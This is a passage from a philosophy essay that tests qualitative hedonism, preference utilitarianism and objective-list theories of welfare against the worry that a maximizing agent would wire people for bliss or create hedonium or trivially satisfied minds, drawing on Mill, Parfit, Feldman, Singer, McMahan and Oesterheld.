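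A harder problem is that people who know both kinds often choose the lower. Mill puts some of these choices down to weakness of will. In other cases he thinks people have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he compares to a tender plant that dies without nourishment. He could say the same of anyone who tried the electrode and asked to stay on it. That might be true of her, but if every such person is disqualified, the test can hardly go against Mill, and its result is weaker evidence. Nor has anybody yet felt the bliss that a powerful machine could supply, so this comparison has no competent judges at all. (An agent that could alter people, or make new ones, could also produce judges who give whatever verdict it wanted.)

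Mill thought a life of continuous rapture was obviously impossible, because exalted pleasure lasts only moments, or at most hours or days. He defined happiness as a life of many varied pleasures, more active than passive, with a few moments of rapture. He therefore didn't expect anyone to have to compare the two lives. Once a machine can make rapture permanent, the case for the varied life depends entirely on the quality of its pleasures.

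### How much better the higher pleasures are

Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers it a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but will never tire of it. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

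On Bentham's scale, where value depends on intensity and duration, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. Many people can't accept this. Saying that Haydn's pleasures are of higher quality doesn't help much if it means only that each is worth some fixed number of the oyster's. If one year of Haydn's life is worth ten thousand oyster years, the oyster's life is better once it exceeds 770,000 years. To choose Haydn however long an oyster life the angel offers, the soul has to believe that no amount of the lower pleasure can equal his life.

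Scholars disagree about whether Mill believed this. Riley (2008), in *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?*, says that he did, and that higher pleasures are infinitely superior to lower ones. Schmidt-Petri, in *On an Interpretation of Mill's Qualitative Utilitarianism*, defends a weaker reading, that the judges' preference shows only that one pleasure is more valuable than another in a given comparison. Saunders (2011), in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill*, disagrees with both. He denies that quality reduces to any amount of quantity, finite or infinite, but sees no reason to think people must always prefer the higher pleasure. In *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, he compares pleasures to wine, where a buyer can trade quality against quantity.

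The wording of the test favours the weaker readings. A decided preference is enough to make a pleasure more desirable, and Mill treats the refusal to exchange it for any quantity of another pleasure as a further, stronger case. Even then, he says that quantity is of small account, not that it is irrelevant. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, points out that the passage requires the higher pleasure to outweigh only as much of the lower as a person could experience, rather than every finite amount.

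The weaker readings protect less against a pleasure maximizer. No human could experience a million years in a warm bath, or the pleasure of a trillion separate minds, so on Beaumont's reading the judges' refusal does not cover either case. On Saunders's reading, enough simple bliss may be worth the loss of all poetry, unless each further amount of bliss counts for less. Saunders thinks his reading can handle the case of Haydn and the oyster, but it can't do so with a fixed rate of exchange between pleasures.

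Mill's judges compare pleasures they might have themselves, but hedonium spreads its pleasure over a vast number of minds. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) note that a higher good could outrank any amount of a lower one within a life but not across a population, or the reverse. Derek Parfit thought that, within his own life, a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity barely worth living, in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes. To reject hedonium for a similar reason, a utilitarian must claim that a higher good outranks any amount of a lower one in the world as a whole.

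### The price of strict superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call one good *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and *weakly superior* if some sufficient amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Crisp interprets Mill as making the strong claim, on which one afternoon of conducting the Oxford Symphony is better than any quantity of an oyster's pleasure. The weak claim is that enough such afternoons are better than any quantity of it.

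To see what the strong claim implies, suppose Haydn's pleasure in conducting changes in ninety-nine steps, each dulling his attention and understanding very slightly, until only the pleasure of a warm bath is left. This gives a series of a hundred pleasures, P1 to P100. Suppose also that greater quantity can always make up for so small a loss, so that two episodes of any pleasure in the series are at least as good as one of the pleasure just before it. Then two episodes of P2 are at least as good as one of P1. Since each episode of P2 can be replaced with two of P3, four episodes of P3 are also at least as good as one of P1. By the end of the series, 2⁹⁹ warm baths, or about 6 × 10²⁹, are at least as good as conducting the symphony.

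The argument holds even if some steps need a thousand episodes instead of two, as long as the number is always finite. Anyone who thinks P1 strongly superior to P100 must therefore say that at least one pleasure in the chain is better than any quantity of its slightly duller neighbour. Crisp asks in a note why a small change should make an infinitely large difference. A defender might put the break where some faculty fails, such as where the listener can no longer follow the melody. But people lose a melody by degrees, so we can divide that loss into small steps too.

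One way to avoid this abrupt break is to reject Independence, the principle that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good does not make the whole worse. The chain of replacements relies on this principle, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example in which it fails. The first units of three goods, here called A, B and C, are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the one before.

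| | One unit | Two units | Three units | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of A is better than any number of units of C, whose total value never reaches 4, so A is strongly superior to C. But three units of B are better than one of A, and three of C are better than one of B, so A is not strongly superior to B, nor is B strongly superior to C.

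The example still contains weak breaks. Two units of A, worth 7.5, are better than any number of units of B, and two of B are better than any number of C. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that such breaks are unavoidable, assuming only that we can rank all the goods consistently. Suppose that some quantity of A is better than any quantity of C. If A is not weakly superior to B, then some quantity of B is at least as good as that quantity of A. That quantity of B is therefore better than any quantity of C, so B is weakly superior to C. We can repeat this reasoning along a longer chain to show that there is a weak break between at least one pair of neighbours.

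A classical utilitarian will find it hard to give up Independence, because she has always counted each pleasure at its own value and added up the results. In the example, the hundredth unit of C adds almost nothing to the value of the whole, even if the person who has it enjoys it as much as the first. That may be tolerable within one life, where we often think variety is worth having. When the units are in different lives, a newcomer's pleasure counts for less because there are already many others like her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report that Parfit and the philosopher Theodore Sider both considered a limit of this kind for populations, but neither endorsed it because of its other implications. Yet if the utilitarian keeps Independence, every weak superiority is also a strong one, and she faces the abrupt break again.

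Strict superiority also leads to poor choices in practice. Crisp would rather read all of Jane Austen than have any amount of mild massage. But he would give up *Northanger Abbey* for a huge and varied supply of lower pleasures if he could keep the other novels. Strict superiority rules out that exchange. When outcomes are uncertain, it may also rank a tiny chance of one more higher pleasure, such as hearing another symphony, above the certainty of any amount of lower pleasure.

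Weak superiority between whole lives seems the most defensible version. Crisp finds Mill more convincing about "modes of existence" than about single pleasures. Cato points out that someone can hold that enough wonderful lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living without saying this of a single wonderful life. A utilitarian who takes this view can prefer a world of flourishing people to any amount of hedonium. But she must still accept that, in a gradual chain of lives, some life is weakly superior to a nearly identical one next to it. In their earlier article, *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree whether this result is a reason to give up superiority or a sign that weak superiority is a less dramatic difference than it sounds.

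### The dilemma about quality

The Victorian and Edwardian critics T. H. Green, F. H. Bradley and G. E. Moore raised a more basic objection, arguing that Mill must choose between his hedonism and his distinction between higher and lower pleasures. If a higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, it contains more pleasure, and the difference in quality is just a difference in quantity. If it is better for another reason, such as being noble, then something besides pleasure has value.

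Crisp replies that the critics assume without proof that only duration and intensity determine how pleasant an experience is. Mill can say that the nature of the experience matters too. A higher pleasure is then good only because it is pleasant, and its nobility affects how pleasant it is, just as its lasting four minutes does. If someone asks *why* nobility has this effect, Mill can answer that it simply does, since Bentham has no better explanation of why intensity matters.

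Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, separates the things that have value from the facts that determine how much value they have. Suppose that reading Plato and skimming stones give pleasures of equal duration and intensity. A qualitative hedonist can count the pleasure of reading Plato as worth more, for example by multiplying its amount by three. But if the reader is bored, there is no pleasure to multiply and the reading has no value, so pleasure is still the only thing that is good in itself.

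Feldman attacks the conception of pleasure behind the dilemma. In an essay from the 1990s, *Mill, Moore, and the consistency of qualified hedonism*, he argues that the standard formulations of hedonism are too confused to be tested for consistency with each other. Moore and many others thought that pleasure was a special, uniform sensation, and that hedonism was the view that this sensation is what has value. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* (1997), Feldman denies that pleasures share any such feeling. If he is right, we can't think of a higher pleasure as more of the same sensation. *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value* adds that Moore misread Mill because he didn't notice how unusual his own conception of intrinsic value was.

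These replies succeed against the charge of inconsistency, but Crisp and Fletcher both ask why nobility, if it can make an enjoyable experience better, can't also add something to a life without enjoyment. Crisp thinks it can, and that Mill's account therefore leads away from hedonism. Fletcher observes that most people can see at once why a longer or more intense pleasure is worth more, but that the value of quality remains mysterious. Higher pleasures don't seem to *feel* superior. Riley, in *Is Qualitative Hedonism Incoherent?*, rejects a similar complaint by Geoffrey Scarre and insists that the distinction between higher and lower pleasures does not rely on any non-hedonistic standard.

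The doubt matters for the wireheading objection because a hedonist might bring in quality only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Fletcher, following Feldman, says that getting the right answer about Plato and the stones is not a good enough reason to believe in quality, and the same goes for hedonium. Still, the critic claimed to have refuted hedonism by showing that it implies something dreadful. If a consistent form of hedonism lacks that implication, the refutation does not cover every form.

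### What the experience machine can still supply

Qualitative hedonism works best against the electrode and the drug. Both give a person one sensation, however strong, in place of the pleasures of understanding, conversation and music. If those pleasures are better in kind, and quantity can't make up the difference, the exchange leaves her worse off. The same reply applies to a universe of tiny minds that repeat a single sensation.

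Nozick's machine does not require her to make this exchange, because it can supply the experience of writing a great poem, with every pleasure of thought and imagination that a real poet feels. If the quality of a pleasure depends only on what the experience is like, the machine's pleasures are as high as any. A maximizer that accepted Mill's distinction would then replace electrodes with machines like Nozick's.

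Crisp tests Mill's view with another pair of lives that feel much the same. Ahmed enjoys a life of intellectual and moral pursuits, while Bina lies in a coma in which memory and imagination give her roughly the same experiences. Mill could still rank Ahmed's life higher by saying that genuine experiences are more pleasurable. His judges could agree, since most people have had vivid dreams and can compare them with waking life. But then Bina would not be the final authority on how pleasurable her own experiences are, which is a strange claim for a hedonist to make. Crisp thinks it is simpler to admit that the genuineness of an experience adds value in its own right.

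Feldman developed the hedonist's best alternative. He treats pleasure as an attitude rather than a sensation. A person is pleased *about* something, such as having written a poem, whether or not it really happened. On truth-adjusted attitudinal hedonism, a pleasure is worth more when its object is real. Suppose pleasure in something real counts in full and pleasure in something unreal counts at one tenth. A year on the machine with 100 units of pleasure is then worth 10, and an ordinary year with 20 units is worth 20. The theory also implies, as most people believe, that the businessman whose family only pretends to love him is worse off than his double whose family does love him.

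In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman defends such adjustments, and Mill's too, against Moore. He says the adjusted theories are still hedonistic because everything with basic value in them is a pleasure or a pain. The truth-adjusted theory meets that standard, but the standard is generous. Feldman himself stresses how flexible hedonism is, and constructs versions equivalent to Moore's supposedly anti-hedonistic theory and to the Aristotelian theory that the good life is one of virtue.

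The theory gives up the claim that the best life depends solely on how that life feels, which is the claim Nozick attacked. Its defender also loses the strongest argument for trusting our judgment about pleasure. Even if she can tell by introspection that pleasure is good, she can't tell that way whether the poem she is pleased about exists, let alone that its existence makes her pleasure better. Nor can she combine this reply with Silverstein's, which dismisses the attachment to reality as a product of conditioning, because she relies on that attachment to justify the adjustment.

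The truth adjustment also fails to stop a maximizer from choosing the machine. With a discount of nine tenths, the machine becomes the better choice again once it gives more than ten times the pleasure of ordinary life. Counting pleasures in unreal things for nothing prevents this, but it makes Bina's life worth no more than a blank coma, and Crisp reasonably objects that she gets *something* out of it. Pleasure in trivial truths would also count in full, even a very small mind's endless, intense delight in the fact that two and two make four.

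Feldman can exclude such a mind by adjusting a pleasure's value for whether its object deserves the pleasure, as well as for whether the object is real. A hedonist who makes enough of these adjustments will value the enjoyment of knowledge, friendship and achievement much as an objective-list theorist does. The two would still disagree about Crisp's example of a morose naturalist who catalogues the plants and animals of an unexplored part of Africa. He doesn't mind the work but takes no pleasure in it. Crisp thinks the achievement makes the man's life better for him, but a hedonist has to deny this however many adjustments she makes.

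## The reply from preferences: welfare is getting what one wants

If Crisp's naturalist wants to finish his catalogue, a preference theorist can say that finishing it is good for him even though he never enjoys it. On her theory, even pleasure is good for people only because they want it. A utilitarian who accepts this theory still has to produce the greatest total welfare, but she adds up satisfied preferences instead of pleasures.

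Many utilitarians took this position in the second half of the twentieth century. The economist John Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for a person can only be what that person wants. R. M. Hare argued from the logic of moral language that anyone who says what ought to be done must be willing to accept the same judgment in the place of each person affected. If she fully imagines being in their places, she will want for each of them what they want for themselves, and must then weigh all these preferences as if they were her own. Peter Singer, whom Hare mentored at Oxford, defended the preference view in three editions of *Practical Ethics*, the last in 2011. McMahan (2025) notes in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?* that Singer has since become a hedonist.

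The theory protects people from the genie because a preference is satisfied only if the world really is as the person wants it. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that she need not know that her preference is satisfied or feel anything. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines an exile who wanted above all to be a good parent. His children's lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made, but he never hears of it. This is bad for the exile on what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's preferences about his own life.

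Most people want friends who really care about them, and want to achieve things rather than just seem to. An agent that wires them for bliss permanently frustrates these preferences, even if they never notice. The preference theory also explains why Kagan's deceived businessman is worse off than his double.

Parfit contrasts the Success Theory with Preference-Hedonism, which counts only preferences about one's own experiences. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Preference-Hedonism implies that his life went better without them, so it gives a reason against wiring people with preferences like Freud's. But it gives no reason against Nozick's machine, which could have given Freud the experience of thinking clearly.

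### Which preferences count

The simplest theory counts every preference, including some that have no bearing on the person's welfare. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowledge. It's hard to believe that this makes Parfit's life better. Greaves and Lederman list this kind of case among the standard objections to the theory, with donations to charity as their example. They add that a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but she can't be better off in A than in B, in B than in C, and in C than in A.

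The Success Theory avoids the problem of the stranger by leaving out preferences that are not about one's own life. But this restriction weakens the reply to the pleasure maximizer. Suppose everyone alive is appalled that an agent will turn an uninhabited galaxy into hedonium after they are dead. Their preference is about the universe, not their own lives, so on the Success Theory the agent makes nobody worse off by ignoring it. A utilitarian who wants this preference to count must accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit, or else promote something besides welfare.

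People also want things because of mistakes, as when someone wants to drink from a glass that she doesn't know contains poison. Many preference theorists therefore appeal to idealized preferences, those a person would have if she were better informed and reasoned well. Harsanyi called these her true preferences. Richard Brandt counted the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton's version deals with a further problem, which is that a fully informed person may want things that are useless to someone less informed. An expert on wine might want a rare Burgundy that I couldn't tell from a cheap one. Railton therefore asks what a person's informed self would want her to want in her actual situation. (Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for the goal of a powerful AI, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole.)

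Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because no single informed viewpoint can compare all the lives a person might lead. Suppose a woman could live in a secluded religious community or as a war correspondent. To compare them, her informed self must know what each life is like from the inside. But not knowing the other life is part of what the secluded life is like. She could try the lives in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. She would then be someone who fits none of the lives, and her reaction to so many memories might depend on the order in which they returned.

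The difficulty is worse for permanent bliss, and it affects Mill's competent judges too. A person who has felt the bliss may crave it afterwards, and then she prefers it because of the craving rather than because she has judged it better. If she has been shielded from the craving, she may not know what the bliss is like. A preference theorist could answer that when equally well-informed versions of a person disagree, neither life is better for her. That answer is reasonable for the convent and the war, but it is less helpful to a utilitarian, who has to add up everyone's welfare.

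Information does not guarantee sensible preferences either. Parfit takes from John Rawls the example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. He knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead, and still prefers counting grass. Another man, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to cause other people as much pain as he can without being caught. On the Success Theory, each man's preferred life could be the best one for him. Harsanyi left malicious preferences out of the social total, but that decides only whether they count morally, not whether satisfying them benefits the sadist. Sidgwick considered defining a person's good by informed desire, and then required the desires to be in harmony with reason. This requirement excludes the grass counter's preference, but it assumes that some things are worth wanting whether or not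 anyone wants them.

### People whom the machine would suit

Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg argued in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) that if Nozick's machine is a problem for hedonism, it is also a problem for the preference theory. A person might want nothing except pleasant experiences and not care whether they are of anything real. The machine would satisfy every preference she has, so the theory implies that a life on it is ideal for her. As Bramble observed, people tend to think she would be making a mistake by plugging in. If people's judgment about the machine is good evidence against hedonism, it is hard to see why it should stop being evidence when the person wants to plug in.

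A preference theorist can appeal to idealized preferences and say that someone who wants the machine would change her mind if she knew more. She might, but she might also find the bliss better than she had expected. It is more honest to accept that the machine is best for her. This is a less troubling conclusion than the hedonist's, because the preference theorist recommends the machine only for people who want it, and the world that most of us find horrible is not one where people live this way because they asked to. But the preference theorist's objection to wiring *everyone* then depends on what people happen to want, so if everyone came to want only bliss, she would have to recommend the machine for everyone.

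The machine can threaten the theory even for people who care about reality. Parfit points out that we can't look only at the preferences a person has in the life she actually chooses, because she might have been glad of either choice. If he stays at home to read *King Lear*, he will be glad that he did, and if he goes to a party he will be glad of that. His solution is to compare the strength of these preferences, so that *King Lear* is better if it would leave him very glad and the party only mildly so. But a machine might leave its users more intensely glad than any ordinary life could. (Whether an agent may produce preferences in order to satisfy them is a further question.)

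Parfit uses an addictive drug to illustrate the trouble with strong preferences. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, and you have ample supplies of the drug for life. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day is the same as before. You didn't want to become an addict, and you always regret it.

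*Summative* theories add up all of a person's satisfied preferences, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug and then supplies enough of it to satisfy your craving every morning. If each satisfied craving counts for 10, and your lasting wish not to be an addict counts for 1,000 in all, these theories imply that after 101 mornings the addiction has made you better off. Parfit finds this implausible, and a hedonist need not accept it either, because the drug gives you no pleasure.

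A preference theory can't ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have, as Parfit shows with the case of pain. Someone in great pain has a strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire. If the theory ignored the desire, it would imply that her pain isn't bad for her, which is absurd.

Parfit therefore favours *global* theories, which count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. You already considered the morning cravings when you decided that you didn't want to be an addict, so they don't count again. Global theories also handle a choice much like the one between Haydn and the oyster. Most people would prefer fifty excellent years to an endless life barely worth living, so on a global theory the fifty years are better for them, even though the endless life would eventually contain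 more satisfied desires.

A mind that repeats one experience in a loop has no view of its life as a whole, so a universe of such minds has no welfare on a global theory. But newborn babies and mice have no such view either, and a utilitarian can hardly say that nothing is good or bad for them. A slightly more complex mind that looks back on a dull hour and approves of it could also have welfare on the theory. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organization, argues that the global theory is the same as the view, popular among social scientists, that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, and rejects both as implausible.

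### Whether it is good to create a preference and satisfy it

The addict's cravings are new preferences, created and then satisfied. An agent that can make minds can create and satisfy preferences on any scale, so a preference utilitarian has to decide whether doing so adds any value. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put this challenge to Singer in his review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics*. Singer had argued that killing a person who wants to go on living wrongs her in a way that creating someone else can't make up for. Hart asked why new preferences created to replace her desire to live can't outweigh it, if other people's preferences can.

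Suppose that Maria's only preference is to go on living, with a strength of 10. An agent has three options. It can leave her alone. It can kill her painlessly and use her resources to make 1,000 simple minds, each of which wants only, with a strength of 1, that a certain lamp stay lit, and then keep the lamp lit. Or it can leave her alone and create a child, Leo, whose preferences have a total strength of 100 and are all satisfied except one of strength 1. On a *credit* view, a satisfied preference adds its strength to the total and a frustrated one subtracts it. A *debit* view differs only in that a satisfied preference adds nothing.

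| Outcome | Credit view | Debit view |
|---|---|---|
| Maria lives | 10 | 0 |
| Maria dies, 1,000 lamp minds exist | −10 + 1,000 = 990 | −10 |
| Maria lives and Leo is born | 10 + 99 − 1 = 108 | −1 |
| Nobody ever exists | 0 | 0 |

On the credit view, the agent should kill Maria and make the lamp minds. These minds are the preference theorist's equivalent of hedonium, and her theory doesn't require them to feel pleasure. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some software may already have desires. They discuss language agents, which combine a large language model with stored text that records the agent's observations, goals and plans. One such agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the residents and asked what they would like to do. On most of the philosophical theories they consider, this is enough for the agent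 to have a desire, even without conscious feeling. If a satisfied desire is a benefit, an agent that is easy to copy and satisfy could supply a great many benefits.

The debit view gives Maria's life priority. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the principle behind it, that a satisfied preference is, other things being equal, exactly as good as no preference. He calls this antifrustrationism. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, supports a similar view with the example of thirst. We have a reason to give water to a thirsty person, but no reason to make someone thirsty just to give her water. We take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating. Singer compares a new preference to a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference cancels the debit.

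On the debit view, as the table shows, Leo's birth makes the outcome worse even though he gets nearly everything he wants. The view also implies that no outcome is better than one in which nobody ever exists. Singer admits that this is a serious objection. He imagines a universe of several billion people who lead rich lives full of love, knowledge and music but can't satisfy quite all their desires, and he thinks it is obviously better than a universe without sentient life. He therefore adds a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, such as pleasure or perhaps love and knowledge. He concedes that a preference utilitarian could instead call the empty universe just as good, and say that we resist this conclusion because of an evolved instinct to reproduce.

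McMahan argues that the second kind of value brings Hart's challenge back. Suppose Leo's life contains 50 units of it, and Maria's remaining life would contain 50 too. If these units can make up for Leo's one frustrated preference, they can also make up for Maria's. Giving frustrated preferences thirty times the weight only raises the number of children needed to justify killing Maria. Leo's birth is then worth 50 − 30 = 20, while killing Maria loses 350, which is 300 for her preference and 50 for the rest of her life. Eighteen children like Leo, worth 360, would justify killing her. Singer could say that no amount of this value makes up for any frustrated preference, but then it would be wrong to have Leo.

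In his reply to his commentators, published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer accepts that credits can outweigh debits. He insists only that creating one new life as good as Maria's doesn't make up for killing her. That is consistent with his view, but it offers little protection against an agent that can create millions of new lives.

McMahan also thinks that the debit view misdescribes many desires. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if one is going to stay alive, and categorical desires, which give one a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, but a desire to write a novel or see one's children grow up can be categorical. Satisfying a categorical desire seems to do more than end a discomfort. If satisfying a desire only cancelled a debit, nobody could have positive welfare and no life would be worth living.

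He is right about the novel, but the debit view seems right about the lamp. If we make a mind to want the lamp lit, keeping it lit for that mind doesn't look like an achievement. Yet the theory treats the two desires alike if they are equally strong. Anyone who counts satisfying the desire to write a novel as a benefit, but not satisfying the desire about the lamp, must be relying on something besides satisfaction, such as the worth of what a person wants or the pleasure she takes in it.

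Another possibility is to count only the preferences of those who exist or will exist whatever the agent does. The agent then has no reason to make lamp minds and a strong reason to spare Maria, and the theory is neutral about Leo. But it also implies that there is nothing wrong with creating someone whose every preference will be frustrated, and both Singer and McMahan reject it for that reason. McMahan gives existing people's interests more weight than the good of creating new people, and adds a moral constraint against killing. He says he can't accept any form of utilitarianism, because each plausible one would allow a person's death for the sake of enough new lives.

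### Writing the theory down for a machine

Caspar Oesterheld nonetheless thinks that preference utilitarianism is the best moral theory to give a machine. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he considers a common objection to such proposals, that a machine strictly applying some principle would bring about a result nobody wants, such as dictatorship, killing people for their organs, or so much happiness that everyone is bored. Oesterheld replies that a machine that satisfies preferences will not produce a result that nobody wants. If people want to govern themselves, the machine will let them unless other preferences are more important. It may even have to follow rules against killing, if people want it to.

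He also thinks the theory is easier to define. He doubts that anyone can say what pleasure is for an arbitrary agent without relying on what that agent prefers. A list of human values would be long and hard to get right, whereas a general definition of a preference would cover whatever any creature values. He says the remaining task is to find a simple definition.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, attempts one. Economists usually start with a list of agents and a utility function for each, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. A physical world doesn't come with such a list. Oesterheld therefore works with a cellular automaton, a simplified world made of cells whose states change over time by a fixed rule. A structure is any pattern of states in a finite region. He asks how plausible it is that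 a given structure *s* has a utility function *u*, and answers with Bayes' theorem:

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximize *u* would choose structure *s*. It is low when many other structures would serve *u* equally well. For example, entropy increases almost everywhere, whatever structures are present, so the fact that a structure increases entropy does not show that it wants more entropy. P(*u*) is higher for simpler utility functions, and P(*s*) is the overall probability of the structure.

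The welfare of a structure is the sum, over all possible utility functions *u*, of P(*u* | *s*) times the value *u* assigns to the entire history of the world. The machine adds up the welfare of all structures at all times. It can't satisfy a preference for real friends with imaginary ones, because *u* applies to the history and not to anyone's beliefs about it. The formula also counts preferences about distant galaxies and Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery, since the history includes everything that happens.

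Oesterheld acknowledges that this leaves many problems unresolved. Nobody can compute the sums, and a machine would need complete information about the world at the level of particles to apply the formula. The probabilities are partly subjective, and defining a rational designer requires settling disputes in decision theory. The infinite sums may not converge. The formula also provides no way to compare different people's preferences. Doubling all the numbers in someone's utility function leaves her preferences the same but gives them twice the weight in the total.

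It also counts every structure to some degree, so Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* leans towards idealized preferences but also leaves open which entities count as agents and how strong their preferences are. niplav (2023) remains unconvinced by preference utilitarianism, partly because it is unclear where preferences are located in the physical world.

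The formula doesn't resolve Hart's challenge either. Every region contains exactly one structure at each moment, so the machine can't add structures, but it can turn a lifeless one into a mind. Oesterheld expects lifeless structures to get constant utility functions, which give every history the same number, and he calls these functions irrelevant to decisions. But the number matters when the machine can replace a lifeless structure with a mind. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and a fully satisfied mind gets 1. If a lifeless structure gets 0, each new satisfied mind is a gain, and the machine should fill the world with minds that are easy to satisfy. If it gets 1, a satisfied mind is no better than a lifeless structure, which is Fehige's view.

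This weakens the reply that a preference-satisfying machine won't do what nobody wants. If satisfied newcomers count as a gain, the machine might override the wishes of every living person and replace them all with lamp minds, because the newcomers' preferences would outweigh theirs.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Towards a formalization of Hedonic well-being in physicalist world models*, later adapted the method to hedonism by measuring how far a being believes her preferences are fulfilled. On this measure, a person who believes her imaginary friends are real is as well off as someone with real friends. He says the measure probably doesn't capture well-being fully. The adaptation still shows that a programmer who can define preferences and beliefs can also define a kind of pleasure, so ease of definition is a weaker reason to choose preferences than his essay suggests.

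## The reply from objective lists: pleasure is one good among several

If someone wants to write a novel and also wants a certain lamp to stay lit, a preference theorist cannot easily explain why satisfying the first desire benefits her but satisfying the second does not. An objective-list theorist can say that writing a good novel is a worthwhile achievement and a burning lamp is not. On this theory, pleasure is a good too, but only one among several.

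Objective lists differ in which goods they include. The legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven in 1980: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Parfit's examples in 1984 included moral goodness, knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defends pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but leaves out the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

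A person with an electrode in her brain has plenty of pleasure, but she has no friends, achieves nothing and learns nothing. She also lacks autonomy as Hooker defines it, which requires having a variety of important options and making choices that reflect one's own considered judgments. On Nozick's machine she seems to have friends and achievements, but they aren't real. She could still learn some physics there, but Hooker thinks such knowledge matters less than knowing important facts about oneself, and nearly everything she believes about her own life is false. On an objective list theory, her life is therefore poor even though it feels good.

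The list theorist need not object to artificial surroundings as such. People's friendships and discoveries in a shared virtual world could be real if they knew it was virtual. She also need not think highly of a mind that takes endless delight in the fact that two and two make four. Hooker follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in thinking that long and difficult achievements are worth more than easy ones, and that knowledge that explains a lot is worth more than trivia such as an old batting average.

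Richard Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher who leans towards an objective list, stresses that utilitarianism is neutral about what welfare is. A utilitarian can therefore agree with Nozick about the machine, blame hedonism for the blissful world, and still aim to maximize welfare. This is logically correct, but whether the objection affects only hedonism depends on how the items on a list combine, and lists seldom include a rule for this. Fletcher makes no claim about the relative importance of his six goods. Finnis thought that nobody can measure the basic goods against one another, which is one reason he was not a utilitarian.

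### Adding up the goods

The obvious way to combine these goods is to add them up. Geist (2024), in *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, points out that someone can reject hedonism and still consistently choose the machine, because she may think the pleasure there outweighs everything she would lose. If an agent can raise pleasure without limit, the pleasure will eventually outweigh the other goods.

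Suppose an ordinary life contains 20 units of pleasure and 40 units of other goods, such as friendship and knowledge. If a life's value is the sum of its goods, this life is worth 60, and a wired life containing only pleasure is better once it has more than 60 units. The table below compares three lives: the ordinary one, a wired life with 20,480 units of pleasure and no other goods, and a wired life with the same pleasure plus one unit of other goods, such as a shallow friendship. Each row applies a different rule, so values are comparable only within a row.

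| Rule | Ordinary life | Wired life | Wired life with one shallow friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goods add up | 60 | 20,480 | 20,481 |
| Above 20 units, each doubling of pleasure adds 5 | 60 | 70 | 71 |
| Pleasure adds at most 30 | 60 | 30 | 31 |
| Multiply pleasure by the other goods | 800 | 0 | 20,480 |
| Pleasure adds at most as much as the other goods do | 60 | 0 | 2 |

The second row shows that the wired life can overtake the ordinary one even if each extra unit of pleasure is worth less than the last. Eight doublings, to 5,120 units, bring the two lives level, and ten put the wired life ahead. With diminishing value, the ordinary life stays ahead of any wired life only if the total value of pleasure approaches a limit below 60. For example, if *P* units of pleasure are worth 30*P*/(*P* + 10), the 20 units in the ordinary life are worth 20, and no amount is worth 30. The drawback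 is that pleasures which feel the same can count differently. An evening of music adds less to a happy woman's welfare than to a sad woman's, even if they enjoy it equally.

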